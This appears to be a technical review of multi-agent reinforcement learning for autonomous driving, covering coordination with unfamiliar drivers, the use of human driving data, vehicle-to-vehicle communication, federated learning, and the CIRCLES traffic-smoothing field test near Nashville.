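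MADDPG's results conflict most directly. It was the best method at the SMARTS junction and nearly the worst on the track, and in the comparison with the coordinator, a version of it crashed in 35 of 100 tests. DDPG also failed with 40 cars, where PPO succeeded, so some of the apparent differences between centralized and decentralized designs probably come from the algorithms. None of these studies separated the two effects by training PPO with independent learners, with a centralized critic and with a central controller on the same task, with the same reward and over many training runs.

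## What happens when vehicles meet drivers absent from training?

Nearly all of those experiments tested cars with the same partners or the same kind of traffic they had trained with. On a public road, a car also meets human drivers and other companies' cars, so its training score may not show how well it will drive among them.

### Two fleets with opposite rules

Suppose two companies each train a fleet for the two-car junction, and each car can observe whether it is on the left or the right. The first fleet learns that the car on the right goes, while the second learns that the car on the left goes. Each rule works perfectly within its own fleet, where each car earns 2 on average.

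Then a car from the first fleet meets a car from the second:

| | First fleet's car is on the right | First fleet's car is on the left |
|---|---|---|
| **First fleet's car** | Goes | Yields |
| **Second fleet's car** | Goes | Yields |
| **Reward for each car** | −10 | 0 |

Half the encounters are collisions and half are standoffs, so each car earns −5 on average. Neither company could have found the problem by testing its own fleet.

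Each rule is a convention, an arbitrary choice that works only if everyone makes the same one. If many companies each picked one of the two rules at random, half of all pairings between companies would match and earn 2, and the other half would earn −5. The average would be −1.5, which is worse than if no car ever moved. Centralizing the training within each company would not help, because the mismatch is between companies.

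### Zero-shot coordination and Other-Play

Zero-shot coordination means working well with an unfamiliar partner from the first meeting. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) define it as a problem in which designers can agree on a learning method but not on the strategies it should produce, and the resulting policies meet with no time to adapt. One of their examples is autonomous vehicles from several firms facing new traffic situations together every day.

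The usual test is cross-play, in which policies from separate training runs must work together. Researchers compare the result with the score each policy gets with its own training partners. For the two fleets, those scores are −5 and 2.

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, each earns 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they earn nothing. Pairs of agents trained by self-play learn to agree on one of the nine 1-point levers, but different pairs settle on different levers. When agents from different pairs meet and each pulls the lever it learned, they match only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that can be told apart from the rest.

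Other-Play finds such choices by changing self-play in one respect. Before each training episode, it relabels the game at random for each agent, using only relabelings that leave the game itself unchanged. An agent might see lever 3 where its partner sees lever 7. In symbols, the method looks for

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J\bigl(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2)\bigr)\right]$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabeling and $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after relabeling. An arbitrary convention stops paying off in training, because the partner often follows a different version of it.

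At the junction, the relabeling swaps left and right. The rule "the car on the right goes" is then paired with its opposite half the time and averages −1.5. If nothing else distinguishes the cars, the best policy is for each to go one time in seven on either side, which earns 0.29. But suppose the cars can also observe which arrived first, and making the earlier car wait adds extra delay. Letting the first arrival go might earn 1.8 on average, because the cars sometimes arrive too close together to tell which was first. Ordinary self-play would favor a left-right rule, which earns 2 within the fleet. Other-Play would choose the arrival rule, and two fleets trained this way could also expect to earn 1.8 with each other.

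Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see one another's cards but not their own, and must give each other hints. The five colors are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them. For each method, they trained 12 agents, three with each of four network designs.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with other agents |
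|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play, also predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods look equally good until the agents change partners. In one failed pairing, an agent used a color hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

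Other-Play requires the designer to specify in advance which features are interchangeable. This is easy for the colors in a card game but harder for roads, because real junctions are rarely exact mirror images and many driving conventions have no mirror image. For example, if one fleet merges into two-second gaps and another requires at least three seconds, no relabeling turns one convention into the other.

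### Cross-play on simulated roads

Driving experiments have found much smaller losses in cross-play than experiments in Hanabi did. Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) ran an early test in *Nocturne*, which introduced a simulator built from recorded street scenes. They trained a shared policy in five separate runs, then filled scenes with half the cars from one run and half from another. The mixed groups did not perform clearly worse than cars from a single run.

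However, these cars drove poorly. In the main tests, 20.3 percent collided and only 71.7 percent reached their goals, and they did worst where the recorded paths of vehicles crossed. Because they coordinated poorly even with their own copies, they had little coordination to lose when paired with unfamiliar drivers. Vinitsky and colleagues warned that better drivers might learn arbitrary conventions and then fail in cross-play.

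Better driving policies have since passed a similar test. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) presents NOMAD, a method for adapting a driving policy to a new city. In the main experiment, the policy first learned to imitate human drivers in Boston, then practiced by self-play on maps of Singapore, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitated behavior. The share of cars that reached their goals rose from 42 percent to around 90 percent.

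Wang and colleagues ran training five times and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting policies. In the most successful version, cars reached 94.3 percent of their goals whether their partners came from the same run or a different one. Across three pairs of cities and 48 saved versions of the policy, the average difference between the two kinds of partner never exceeded half a percentage point.

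This is good evidence that self-play need not produce incompatible drivers. However, the runs all started from a policy that imitated human drivers, so they shared many conventions before self-play began, and the penalty kept them close to that policy. Wang and colleagues credit this shared starting point for the result. The cross-play results do not show what would have happened without it.

Success fell when the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving. Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars had learned to merge and yield in ways that relied on the other driver cooperating. Sisask and colleagues suspected the same weakness in their Tartu cars.

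### Why two manufacturers are a harder test

Separate runs of one method share the same reward, sensors, network and training roads, so they differ mainly by chance. Two manufacturers could differ in all of these.

Cars trained with different rewards can behave differently even when no arbitrary convention is involved. Suppose another driver goes 15 percent of the time at the two-car junction. For a car trained with the usual −10 for a collision, the expected reward is 1.05 for going and 0.15 for yielding, so it goes. With −20 for a collision, the expected reward for going falls to −0.45, so the car yields. If two makers train with these different penalties, a driver used to one maker's cars will be wrong about what the other's will do.

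Hanabi also shows how much a test can depend on which unfamiliar partners are chosen. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues chose for a test with people scored 23.99 with its training partner and 20.99 with agents that differed only in their random starting point. With 20 members of a board game club, it averaged 9.15. An agent trained with Other-Play averaged 15.75 with the same people. Ordinary human mistakes probably explain some of the drop, but the cross-play scores between runs had given little indication that it would be so large.

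Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested a case between these extremes. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play with different programming details, such as the type of network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained each version eight times to play Yokai, a cooperative game. They discarded 11 versions that played badly even with their own partners. Agents from the remaining 11 averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, a difference well within the margin of error.

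The result supports using separate training runs as an easier substitute for separately written code. But it covers only one game, and every version used Other-Play, a method designed to remove arbitrary conventions. The equivalent on the road would be carmakers agreeing on a training method and then programming it independently. Competitors are unlikely to agree even on a method, and the experiment did not test makers with different methods or rewards.

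### Thirty minutes of human driving

A company cannot retrain human drivers, who already have their own conventions, but it can record their driving and train its cars to fit in. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recorded driving this takes.

They used nine-second street scenes from Waymo's recordings. A small network first learned to imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving. The researchers then froze this network and trained a new policy from scratch by self-play, for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. The reward was simple: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A penalty anchored the new policy to the human one:

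$$L = L_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\sum_a \pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid o)\, \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{human}}(a \mid o)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o)}\right]$$

Training minimizes $L$. $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the ordinary loss, which pushes the policy toward higher rewards. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Han and colleagues also used to score policies. Here it measures how much the new policy, $\pi_\theta$, differs from the imitation of human driving, $\pi_{\text{human}}$, and it becomes large when the new policy rarely does something people often do. The average is over the observations $o$ that the cars encounter in self-play, so the penalty also applies in situations that the recorded drivers never faced. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.075.

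Suppose that human drivers on the right at the junction go 80 percent of the time. For a car on the right, a policy that goes 99 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.43, and one that goes 1 percent of the time has a divergence of 3.19. Either policy could earn the same reward among copies of itself, so even a light penalty on divergence can lead training to the human convention.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 new scenes, both alongside copies of themselves and with one trained car in replayed human traffic. They counted a collision as the trained car's fault if it was moving toward a vehicle in front of it. The table gives the percentage of cars with each outcome.

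| Human driving used | Collisions among copies | At-fault collisions in human traffic | Left the road in human traffic | Safe arrivals in human traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

Compared with plain self-play, training with 30 minutes to 3 hours of human driving data reduced at-fault collisions by about two-thirds. An imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings had an at-fault rate of 1.6 percent. The remaining collisions were also milder. Only 2.0 percent of an anchored policy's at-fault collisions changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with 23.3 percent for plain self-play.

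The share of safe arrivals barely changed, however, because the anchored cars left the road about twice as often, which canceled most of the benefit. They also drove more slowly, averaging 6.4 seconds per scene instead of 3.8. Cars trained with plain self-play mostly followed human paths but drove them faster, because discounting makes earlier rewards worth more. Some of the drop in collisions may therefore come from slower driving rather than better knowledge of human conventions.

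### Recorded drivers do not react

Since replayed drivers never leave their recorded paths, they may hit the trained car from behind or drive into a gap that it has already taken. Counting only collisions where the trained car is at fault removes some of these cases. Replay also hides a failure that matters on real roads, because a trained car and a replayed driver cannot get stuck waiting for each other when the replayed driver always moves on schedule.

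Cornelisse and colleagues therefore ran a second test with the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Vehicles controlled by this model followed their lanes and reacted by changing speed. The table shows percentages from the 200 scenes in which the test car's recorded path crossed other paths most often.

| Human driving used | At fault, replayed traffic | At fault, reacting traffic | Safe arrivals, reacting traffic |
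|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.8 | 89.3 |
| 30 minutes | 2.6 | 2.8 | 89.0 |
| 3 hours | 2.8 | 3.6 | 89.0 |
| 30 hours | 2.1 | 2.2 | 90.8 |

The benefit of the human data is much smaller when the other vehicles react. With 3 hours of data, the at-fault rate is almost the same as with none, and the share of safe arrivals is no higher. These reacting vehicles are not realistic human drivers either, so neither test settles how the cars would perform among people, which Cornelisse and colleagues list as an open question.

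Training directly against recordings has a related weakness. Cars trained that way caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of replayed scenes, the best result of all, but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent when they drove among copies of themselves. They had practiced avoiding only recorded drivers, who never respond to what the car does.

Training can produce traffic that is both human-like and reactive. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) anchors self-play to a large model trained on Waymo's recordings. During training, the large model receives the whole scene and scores every car's actions, while each car acts only on what it can observe nearby. The large model works like a centralized critic, but it scores how human-like an action is instead of predicting future reward. The penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction, so it mainly discourages actions that people rarely take.

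SPACeR scored 0.741 on a 0-to-1 scale of resemblance to recorded traffic, between plain self-play (0.710) and the best imitation model (0.766). Its network is about 50 times smaller than that model and runs nearly ten times as fast, so it can supply traffic for testing other driving software. Chang and colleagues tested 38 planners in SPACeR's traffic and in the imitation model's traffic, and the scores from SPACeR's traffic agreed less with replay tests. They take this as a sign that SPACeR's vehicles react more realistically, which is possible, but unrealistic traffic would also lower the agreement.

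Looking human is different from driving safely among humans. The measure of human likeness can give a low score to a car that safely drives straight on where the recorded driver turned into a parking lot. In experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, the imitation model looked more human than the anchored policies but caused more collisions.

### Changing the traffic around a trained car

Training with one kind of traffic and testing with several others gives a more direct answer. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, selected 1,000 busy street scenes and tested different drivers in different kinds of traffic. A driver scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to arrive. Otherwise it scores up to 100, depending on comfort and lane position. The traffic in the last column is a mix of aggressive, normal and cautious cars, all running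 one Gigaflow-style policy.

| Driver under test | Self-play traffic | Rule-based traffic | Replayed humans | Mixed styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 45.1 | 37.1 | 42.6 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.2 | 24.1 | 20.7 | 12.7 |
| SMART, an imitation model | 33.8 | 28.1 | 38.3 | 14.9 |
| PDM, with the self-play policy as backup | 74.0 | 57.1 | 52.4 | 44.9 |

The self-play policy scores highest in traffic trained the same way and loses more than a third of its score among replayed human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners, but the second row weakens that conclusion. PDM follows fixed rules and had no training partners, yet it also scores highest in self-play traffic, and it loses a larger share of its score in mixed traffic than the self-play policy does. Self-play traffic therefore seems to be easier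 for most drivers.

SMART's results are better evidence that familiar partners matter. It learned from recordings of human drivers, and it is the only driver in the table whose best result is with replayed humans.

The combined planner uses PDM's rules until every option they produce is unacceptable, then switches to the learned policy. It scores highest in every column, though in mixed traffic its lead is within the variation between training runs. Its score still falls 22 points when replayed humans replace self-play traffic, so the rules improve its driving in general without making it much less sensitive to which drivers are around it.

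*CoPark* (2026) reports a similar comparison for parking. One policy, trained by self-play, parked successfully in 84.7 percent of tests with rule-based vehicles that reacted, 79.7 percent with replayed vehicles and 80.4 percent with copies of itself. Its collision rate, however, was lowest with copies, at 3.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent with the rule-based vehicles and 6.0 percent with replayed ones. The copies also competed for space in the aisles. A low collision rate with a new partner does not necessarily mean that the cars can reach their destinations.

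### What each remedy still assumes

Each of these methods removes one assumption about other drivers and leaves another in place:

| Remedy | Assumption it replaces | Assumption it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | Strangers made the same arbitrary choices as the training partners | Strangers trained with Other-Play too, and designers know what is interchangeable |
| Self-play with varied driving styles | Everyone drives in one style | Real drivers fall within the range of styles in training |
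| Training against recordings | Other drivers are copies of the car | Other drivers do not react |
| Anchoring to human driving, including SPACeR | Other drivers follow conventions invented in self-play | Other drivers behave like the people in the recordings |
| Predicting each driver's behavior on the road | Strangers follow a convention known in advance | They keep to it long enough for the car to identify it |

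The remaining assumption, that the other car trained the same way, can lower a car's payoff when it is wrong. At the junction, suppose a car trained with Other-Play, which goes one time in seven, meets a car from the fleet whose rule is that the car on the right goes. The Other-Play car loses 0.57 on average when the other car goes and earns 0.43 when it yields. Its overall average is −0.07, compared with 0.29 when it meets another car trained with Other-Play. This is still a slight loss, but far better than the −5 that opposite conventions produce.

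Anchoring depends on whose driving the company recorded. The policy that imitated Boston's drivers kept to the right, which caused head-on collisions in Singapore, where people drive on the left. Self-play on the Singapore map corrected the habit despite the anchor, because the map shows which way each lane runs. The map does not show how readily people in a city let another driver in, and Wang and colleagues note that local driving culture is harder to learn through self-play.

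## What must be transmitted, and what has been tried on the road?

A car that meets an unfamiliar driver has to predict what that driver will do. Connected cars can send each other their planned actions, which removes some of the uncertainty even if they have never trained together. How much they need to send depends on the design and on whether they are still learning or only driving.

Vehicles can exchange five kinds of data:

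- **Status**, such as position, speed and direction.
- **Observations**, which may be raw camera images or a list of detected objects.
- **Intentions**, such as a planned maneuver or the probability of each possible action.
- **Experience**, the stored observations, actions and rewards that a learner trains on.
- **Policy weights**, the numbers that define the network itself.

| Design | Exchanged during training | Exchanged while driving |
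|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | Nothing | Only what the policy takes as input |
| Centralized critic, separate actors | All cars' observations and actions, and often their policies | Only what the policy takes as input |
| One controller for all cars | All cars' experience | Observations to the controller, actions back to the cars |
| Shared policy | Experience to the learner, new weights back | Only what the policy takes as input |
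| Neighbor-only learning | Weights or reward estimates, between nearby cars | Only what the policy takes as input |
| Federated learning | Weight changes to a server, averaged weights back | Only what the policy takes as input |

In a simulator, the training data only moves within a computer's memory, but it becomes radio traffic when cars learn from real driving. The last column can also leave out a heavy dependence on communication. For example, Nakka and colleagues' merging cars had no central controller but needed constant data about their neighbors.

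### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International, the engineering body that defined the widely used levels of driving automation, sorts cooperation on the road into four classes in its standard J3216. The examples apply these classes to the two-car junction.

| Class | What the sender communicates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Where it is and what it detects | A reports that it is 20 meters away |
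| Intent-sharing | What it plans to do | A reports that it plans to go |
| Agreement-seeking | A proposal that others can accept or refuse | A proposes that B go first, and B accepts |
| Prescriptive | An instruction that the receiver follows | A roadside controller tells A to go and B to yield |

Sharing intentions does not settle who goes first. If both cars announce the same plan and then both switch, they can keep switching together, like the two learners that changed their policies at the same time. An agreement ends this cycle because it commits the cars to different roles.

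A roadside controller that steers every car is in the prescriptive class. Two cars with the same rule for who goes first need only status-sharing, because each can compute its role from their positions. A centralized critic fits no class, since it is used only in training, before the cars reach the road. The standard also has no class for sending experience or policy weights, because it covers cooperation between vehicles that can already drive.

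### How much data is that?

The American standard for short-range status messages is the basic safety message. It typically takes about 300 bytes, including a digital signature, and a car normally sends ten per second. The table compares these messages with other data, assuming three bytes per pixel and four bytes for any other number.

| Data | Size | How often | Average rate per car |
|---|---|---|---|
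| Basic safety message | About 300 bytes | 10 times a second | 24 kbit/s |
| Experience of one merging car in Nakka and colleagues' design | 32 bytes | 10 times a second | 2.6 kbit/s |
| Uncompressed 168-by-168 color image, as in Palanisamy's experiment | 84,672 bytes | 10 times a second | 6.8 Mbit/s |
| The same image, reduced to 128 numbers by a network | 512 bytes | 10 times a second | 41 kbit/s |
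| Policy with 650,000 weights | 2.6 MB | Once a day | 0.24 kbit/s |
| The same policy | 2.6 MB | Once a second | 20.8 Mbit/s |

Sending one small uncompressed camera image ten times a second takes about 280 times the capacity of safety messages. It would overload a 6 Mbit/s channel, a common setting for DSRC, an older short-range radio standard. All the cars in range have to share that channel. Compression helps, but a real car has several cameras with far more pixels. Sending a list of detected objects takes even less capacity, but the receiver then has to rely on the sender's detection software.

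Policy weights are large but rarely urgent. A fleet can download a new policy overnight, whereas a warning about a hidden car is useless if it arrives a few seconds late. Sending weights burdens the network only if cars exchange them continually while learning.

A central learner can also save capacity by giving less detailed instructions. *Self-Regulating Cars* (2025) simulates roads in Mainz, Germany, with one learner that sets a speed limit for each road segment. Fifty segments need 50 numbers, whether they contain 100 cars or 10,000. But a speed limit for a whole segment is too coarse to make one car go and another yield.

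### Late, lost and false messages

A car at 30 m/s moves 3 meters during a message delay of a tenth of a second. Receivers can correct for most of this error by assuming the car keeps its speed. Outdated intentions are harder to correct, since a driver may abandon a lane change just after announcing it.

Messages also get lost, and the effect depends on what a car does when no message arrives. Suppose the cars at the two-car junction use one message per crossing, and one message in ten is lost. In one arrangement, A yields and tells B to go, and B waits unless it receives the message. The pair earns 4 when the message arrives and 0 when it is lost and both cars wait, an average of 3.6. In another, A goes and sends a warning, and B also goes unless it receives the warning. Every lost message then causes a collision, and the average falls to 1.6.

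Repeating a message helps less than it would if losses were independent, because a truck that blocks one attempt will probably block the next. With independent losses, all three attempts would fail in only one in a thousand crossings.

Engineers can write a rule into conventional software for when a message doesn't arrive, but a learned policy's response depends on its training, so the training has to include missing messages. Lifshits and colleagues' cars, for example, did very badly when their coordinator's messages were all zeros.

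A digital signature shows that a certified device sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the content is true. A car with a faulty position sensor can send correctly signed false positions. Cars can also gain by misleading one another. At the junction, a car that always announces it will go earns 3 instead of 1 whenever the other car believes it. Receivers can check some messages against their own sensors, but not messages about things they cannot see, which are often the most useful.

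Status messages create a privacy problem too, because anyone with a receiver nearby can record where a car is. Changing the car's identifier regularly makes tracking harder, but a trip that starts at the same house every morning may still identify the driver. Sharing experience can reveal more, since camera images may show pedestrians, license plates and homes.

### Learning from neighbors

Cars can learn together without a central server by exchanging data only with the cars nearest to them. Suppose eight trucks drive in a platoon, a closely spaced line, and each trains its own copy of a network. After every round of training, each truck combines its weights with those of the trucks directly ahead and behind:

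$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_j + \alpha g_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is truck $i$'s weights, $g_i$ is the improvement computed from its own experience, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $w_{ij}$ is how much truck $i$ counts truck $j$'s weights. For each truck $i$, the $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, and they are zero for trucks that are not neighbors.

No truck needs a link to the whole platoon, but information spreads slowly. What the front truck learns takes seven rounds to reach the last truck, and some of it may never get there if the platoon keeps changing members.

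The trucks can shrink these messages by rounding each weight change at random. For example, a change of 0.3 units becomes 1 unit with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average. The sender then transmits only the nonzero changes. If 5 percent of the weights in a 650,000-weight network have changes to send, and each change needs 21 bits for its position and direction, the message is about 85 kB instead of 2.6 MB. The rounding adds noise, which can slow learning.

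A neighbor that receives a truck's full weights can run the truck's policy in any situation. Rounded weight changes reveal less per message, but a neighbor that knows the starting weights can add up the changes to estimate the current ones.

Cars can keep their policies private by exchanging only their critics, but a critic still reveals which situations its car rates highly. If the critic scores each possible action, a receiver can also guess that the car will usually choose the one with the highest score. Averaging critics makes sense only if they estimate the same quantity, such as the average reward of the platoon. If two cars have different destinations, averaging their critics would make both estimates less accurate.

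### Federated learning

In federated learning, each car trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change in weights to a server. The server averages the changes and sends the new network to every car:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Delta_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change from car $i$. The recordings stay in the cars, which protects privacy better than uploading them. The protection is incomplete, because researchers have shown that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from changes in a network's weights.

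With 650,000 weights, each car transfers 2.6 MB in each direction per round. A thousand rounds come to 5.2 GB per car, which is manageable over home Wi-Fi but expensive over a cellular network.

Averaging can also destroy coordination. Suppose a server averages the policies of the two fleets with opposite left-right rules. In the simplest case, each policy is just a probability for each side, and the averaged policy chooses each side half the time. Two cars using it each earn −1.5 per crossing instead of 2. More training could restore one of the conventions. Coordination is less likely to be lost if all the cars start from the same network and the server averages their policies frequently.

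A single false update can also distort the result. If nine cars raise a weight by 0.1 and one lowers it by 2, the average change is −0.11, so the weight falls even though nine of the ten cars raised it. The median change is 0.1, but using the median could also discard a useful update from the only car that has driven in snow.

Federated learning produces one policy for everyone, so it suits a single operator's fleet better than competing manufacturers. The server and all the cars can run the finished policy, even if encryption hides who contributed what. A more basic problem is that reinforcement learning tries out actions to see what happens, which is dangerous on a public road. Federated learning is easier to use for predicting what other drivers will do, which a car can learn without trying anything risky.

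### Messages that the cars learn to write

Engineers can leave the content of messages to training. Parada, Yu and Angeloudis (2026), in *IntNet*, combine learned messages with explicit intentions. Each car detects other vehicles with 64 simulated laser beams that reach up to 80 meters, and it can exchange messages within 60 meters. At every step, the cars communicate twice:

1. Each car turns its observation into a list of numbers and sends it, together with the probabilities it gave to each of its five actions at the previous step. Parada and colleagues call these probabilities a policy fingerprint.
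2. Each car predicts its own next two observations, works out the action probabilities it would have in each, and sends those as its intentions.

A scheduler determines which cars need to communicate, and another part of the network weights each incoming message. The prediction network trains alongside the policy by comparing its predictions with what the car observes next. If each message contains 128 numbers, one for each unit in the network's encoding layer, the two exchanges total about 570 bytes, nearly the size of two safety messages.

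Parada and colleagues tested the method in three simulated scenes. The table shows the percentage of test episodes in which every connected car arrived. MAGIC and CommNet are earlier methods in which cars send learned messages but not explicit intentions.

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6 | 65.3 | 10.3 |
| CommNet | 64.1 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 | 75.4 | 66.1 |
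| IntNet | 97.1 | 89.7 | 93.2 |

Communication does not always help, since CommNet did worse at the intersection than cars that sent nothing. IntNet's lead over MAGIC was largest at the lane merge, where cars most need to know one another's plans. Like IntNet, MAGIC selects its links and weights its messages, so the intentions shared in IntNet probably explain much of the difference. But Parada and colleagues do not report results for IntNet without intentions, which would have tested this more directly.

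The scheduler cut the share of possible links in use from 100 to 41 percent at the intersection, with no loss of success. IntNet had almost no collisions with two cars, but with ten, at least one car collided in 5.2 percent of episodes, compared with 15.4 percent for IC3Net, another method with learned messages. Success fell when the cars predicted more than two steps ahead. Parada and colleagues leave delays and lost packets to future work, so these results come from a much better link than cars can expect.

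An observer needs about 100 similar encounters to estimate from behavior alone that a car goes 20 percent of the time, give or take 4 points, while a fingerprint gives the number in one message. Each fingerprint covers only the current situation, but a competitor that collects enough of them, along with the situations that produced them, could train a close copy of the policy. The learned part of the message is harder for outsiders to interpret because each fleet would have its own private code. This also means that two manufacturers could not simply connect their cars.

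### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The largest road test of learned traffic control took place near Nashville, Tennessee, in November 2022. The CIRCLES project, a group of universities working with carmakers, sent 100 connected cars into the morning rush on Interstate 24 to reduce stop-and-go waves, which waste fuel through repeated braking and accelerating. These waves start when drivers brake and those behind brake harder, so the slowdown travels backward through traffic even without an accident.

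*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-layer system. Each car sent its speed, position and identity to a server every second over the cellular network. The server combined these reports with average speeds from INRIX, a commercial traffic-data company, and calculated target speeds along the highway. Software in each car then used the targets to adjust the car's driving. The cars did not communicate with one another, and people steered them.

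The INRIX data averaged all the lanes over segments of roughly 500 to 800 meters and usually arrived about three minutes late, though Lee and colleagues cite delays of three to five minutes, and sometimes up to ten. Stop-and-go waves typically move backward at about 5 m/s, so in three minutes a wave travels about 900 meters, more than the length of a segment. The server therefore had to estimate where the waves had gone. Reports from the test cars arrived almost immediately but covered only the places where those cars were.

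Ninety-seven of the cars were Nissan Rogues with a learned controller that only changed two settings on the car's ordinary cruise control, the maximum speed and the following gap. The cruise control kept the car at a safe distance. The controller received the car's own speed, the server's targets, and whether a vehicle was within about 80 meters ahead, but not that vehicle's distance or speed. Leaving out this information let the team equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

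### Training with 24 simulated followers

In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained the controller in a simulation where a lead vehicle replayed a speed recording from Interstate 24. One automated car followed the lead vehicle, and 24 simulated human drivers followed that car according to a formula that made small slowdowns grow into waves. The training recordings covered 8.8 hours of driving.

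The reward counted the average fuel use of the automated car and its 24 followers. It also penalized hard acceleration, straying from the target speed and leaving gaps that were too small or too large. The first version had counted only the automated car's own fuel use and acceleration. In simulation, cars trained with that version crashed, which ended the penalties, or opened huge gaps. With the next version, even controllers that saved fuel for their own car did not save any for the traffic as a whole.

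Adding the followers' fuel use to the reward fixed this, and fuel economy for the whole group rose by 20 percent over the baseline. Jang and colleagues also lengthened the training horizon and gave the controller the lead vehicle's past speeds when they changed the reward, so the new reward may not account for all of the gain. The result still fits the route-choice experiments, in which cars that learned separately benefited everyone more when their rewards included their effects on others.

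Before the road test, the researchers compared the controller with simulated human driving in three kinds of traffic. One car in 25 was automated. The ranges cover two versions of the server's speed planner.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel per mile | Vehicles getting through | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go wave | 17 to 23% less | 2 to 3% more | 2% lower |
| Bottleneck | 3% less | 15% more | 9% higher |
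| Free-flowing | About the same | 2% more | About the same |

In a separate simulation of congested traffic, the cars traveled 9.1 percent farther per gallon. The fuel savings depend on how much stop-and-go driving can be removed, and the researchers used very few recordings for these tests. The figures are more useful for choosing a controller than for predicting savings on the highway.

### How much does the wide-area data help?

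The CIRCLES team also tried to do without live data from the server. They started with a controller that used traffic data from farther down the road, then trained a network to imitate it using only what a car can detect about itself and the vehicle ahead. The network drove in simulation and learned to match the action the original controller would have taken in each situation that came up. Training on the network's own driving matters because a small mistake can put a car in a situation that the original controller would never have reached.

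Over ten simulated scenarios, the original saved 16.57 percent of energy on average and the local imitator saved 14.50 percent. The imitator kept about seven-eighths of the saving without any live data from farther down the road. The approach resembles centralized training with decentralized execution, because the policy depends on the extra information only during training.

The original controller was conventional rather than learned, and the team did not use the imitator in the road test. An imitator may also perform poorly when a jam forms for an unfamiliar reason, because it can't detect anything nearby that would distinguish that jam from the usual waves. Still, the comparison suggests that a car can smooth traffic reasonably well by reacting to the vehicle in front.

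In another simulation, the team used multi-agent reinforcement learning to train automated cars on a California highway with artificial traffic waves. Each car's controller used only the car's own speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. With one car in ten automated, average fuel use fell by 25 percent.

### What the cameras recorded

The 276 roadside cameras along 4.2 miles of the highway recorded nearly every vehicle. Jang and colleagues analyzed the busiest two hours of the three mornings on which the learned controllers ran. Close behind an active test car, speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel per second than farther back. In a sample from one morning, the researchers also measured how widely speeds and accelerations were spread in slower traffic. The measure was 10.23 within 300 meters of a test car and 14.40 between 300 and 600 meters. It is the square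 of an area, so the spread itself was about 16 percent smaller in the nearer group.

These trends are in the hoped-for direction, but they do not establish how much fuel the test saved, because nobody knows what traffic would have been like on the same mornings without the test cars. Jang and colleagues explain that they could not compare different days because traffic varies too much from day to day, and bad weather affected the only day without test cars. They call their findings preliminary.

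A further weakness of the fuel measurements is that some of the apparent saving may come from lower speed. Vehicles close behind the test cars also drove more slowly, and slower vehicles generally burn less fuel per second even if they use just as much per mile. With millions of data points, random noise is a minor concern, but more data would not remove this bias.

The test cars also made up a small share of local traffic. The project's final report to the US Department of Energy, *CIRCLES*, puts it at more than 2 percent, compared with 4 percent in the simulations. Lee and colleagues report that the controllers were active 38 percent of the time on Wednesday and 78 percent on Thursday. If the test cars made up 2 percent of traffic, cars with active controllers made up only about 0.8 percent on Wednesday and 1.6 percent on Thursday.

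Lee and colleagues describe one wave on Wednesday that shrank as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive cars passed through, and shrank again when more active cars arrived. An effective controller would produce this pattern, but this is only one wave, picked out afterward from several mornings of traffic.

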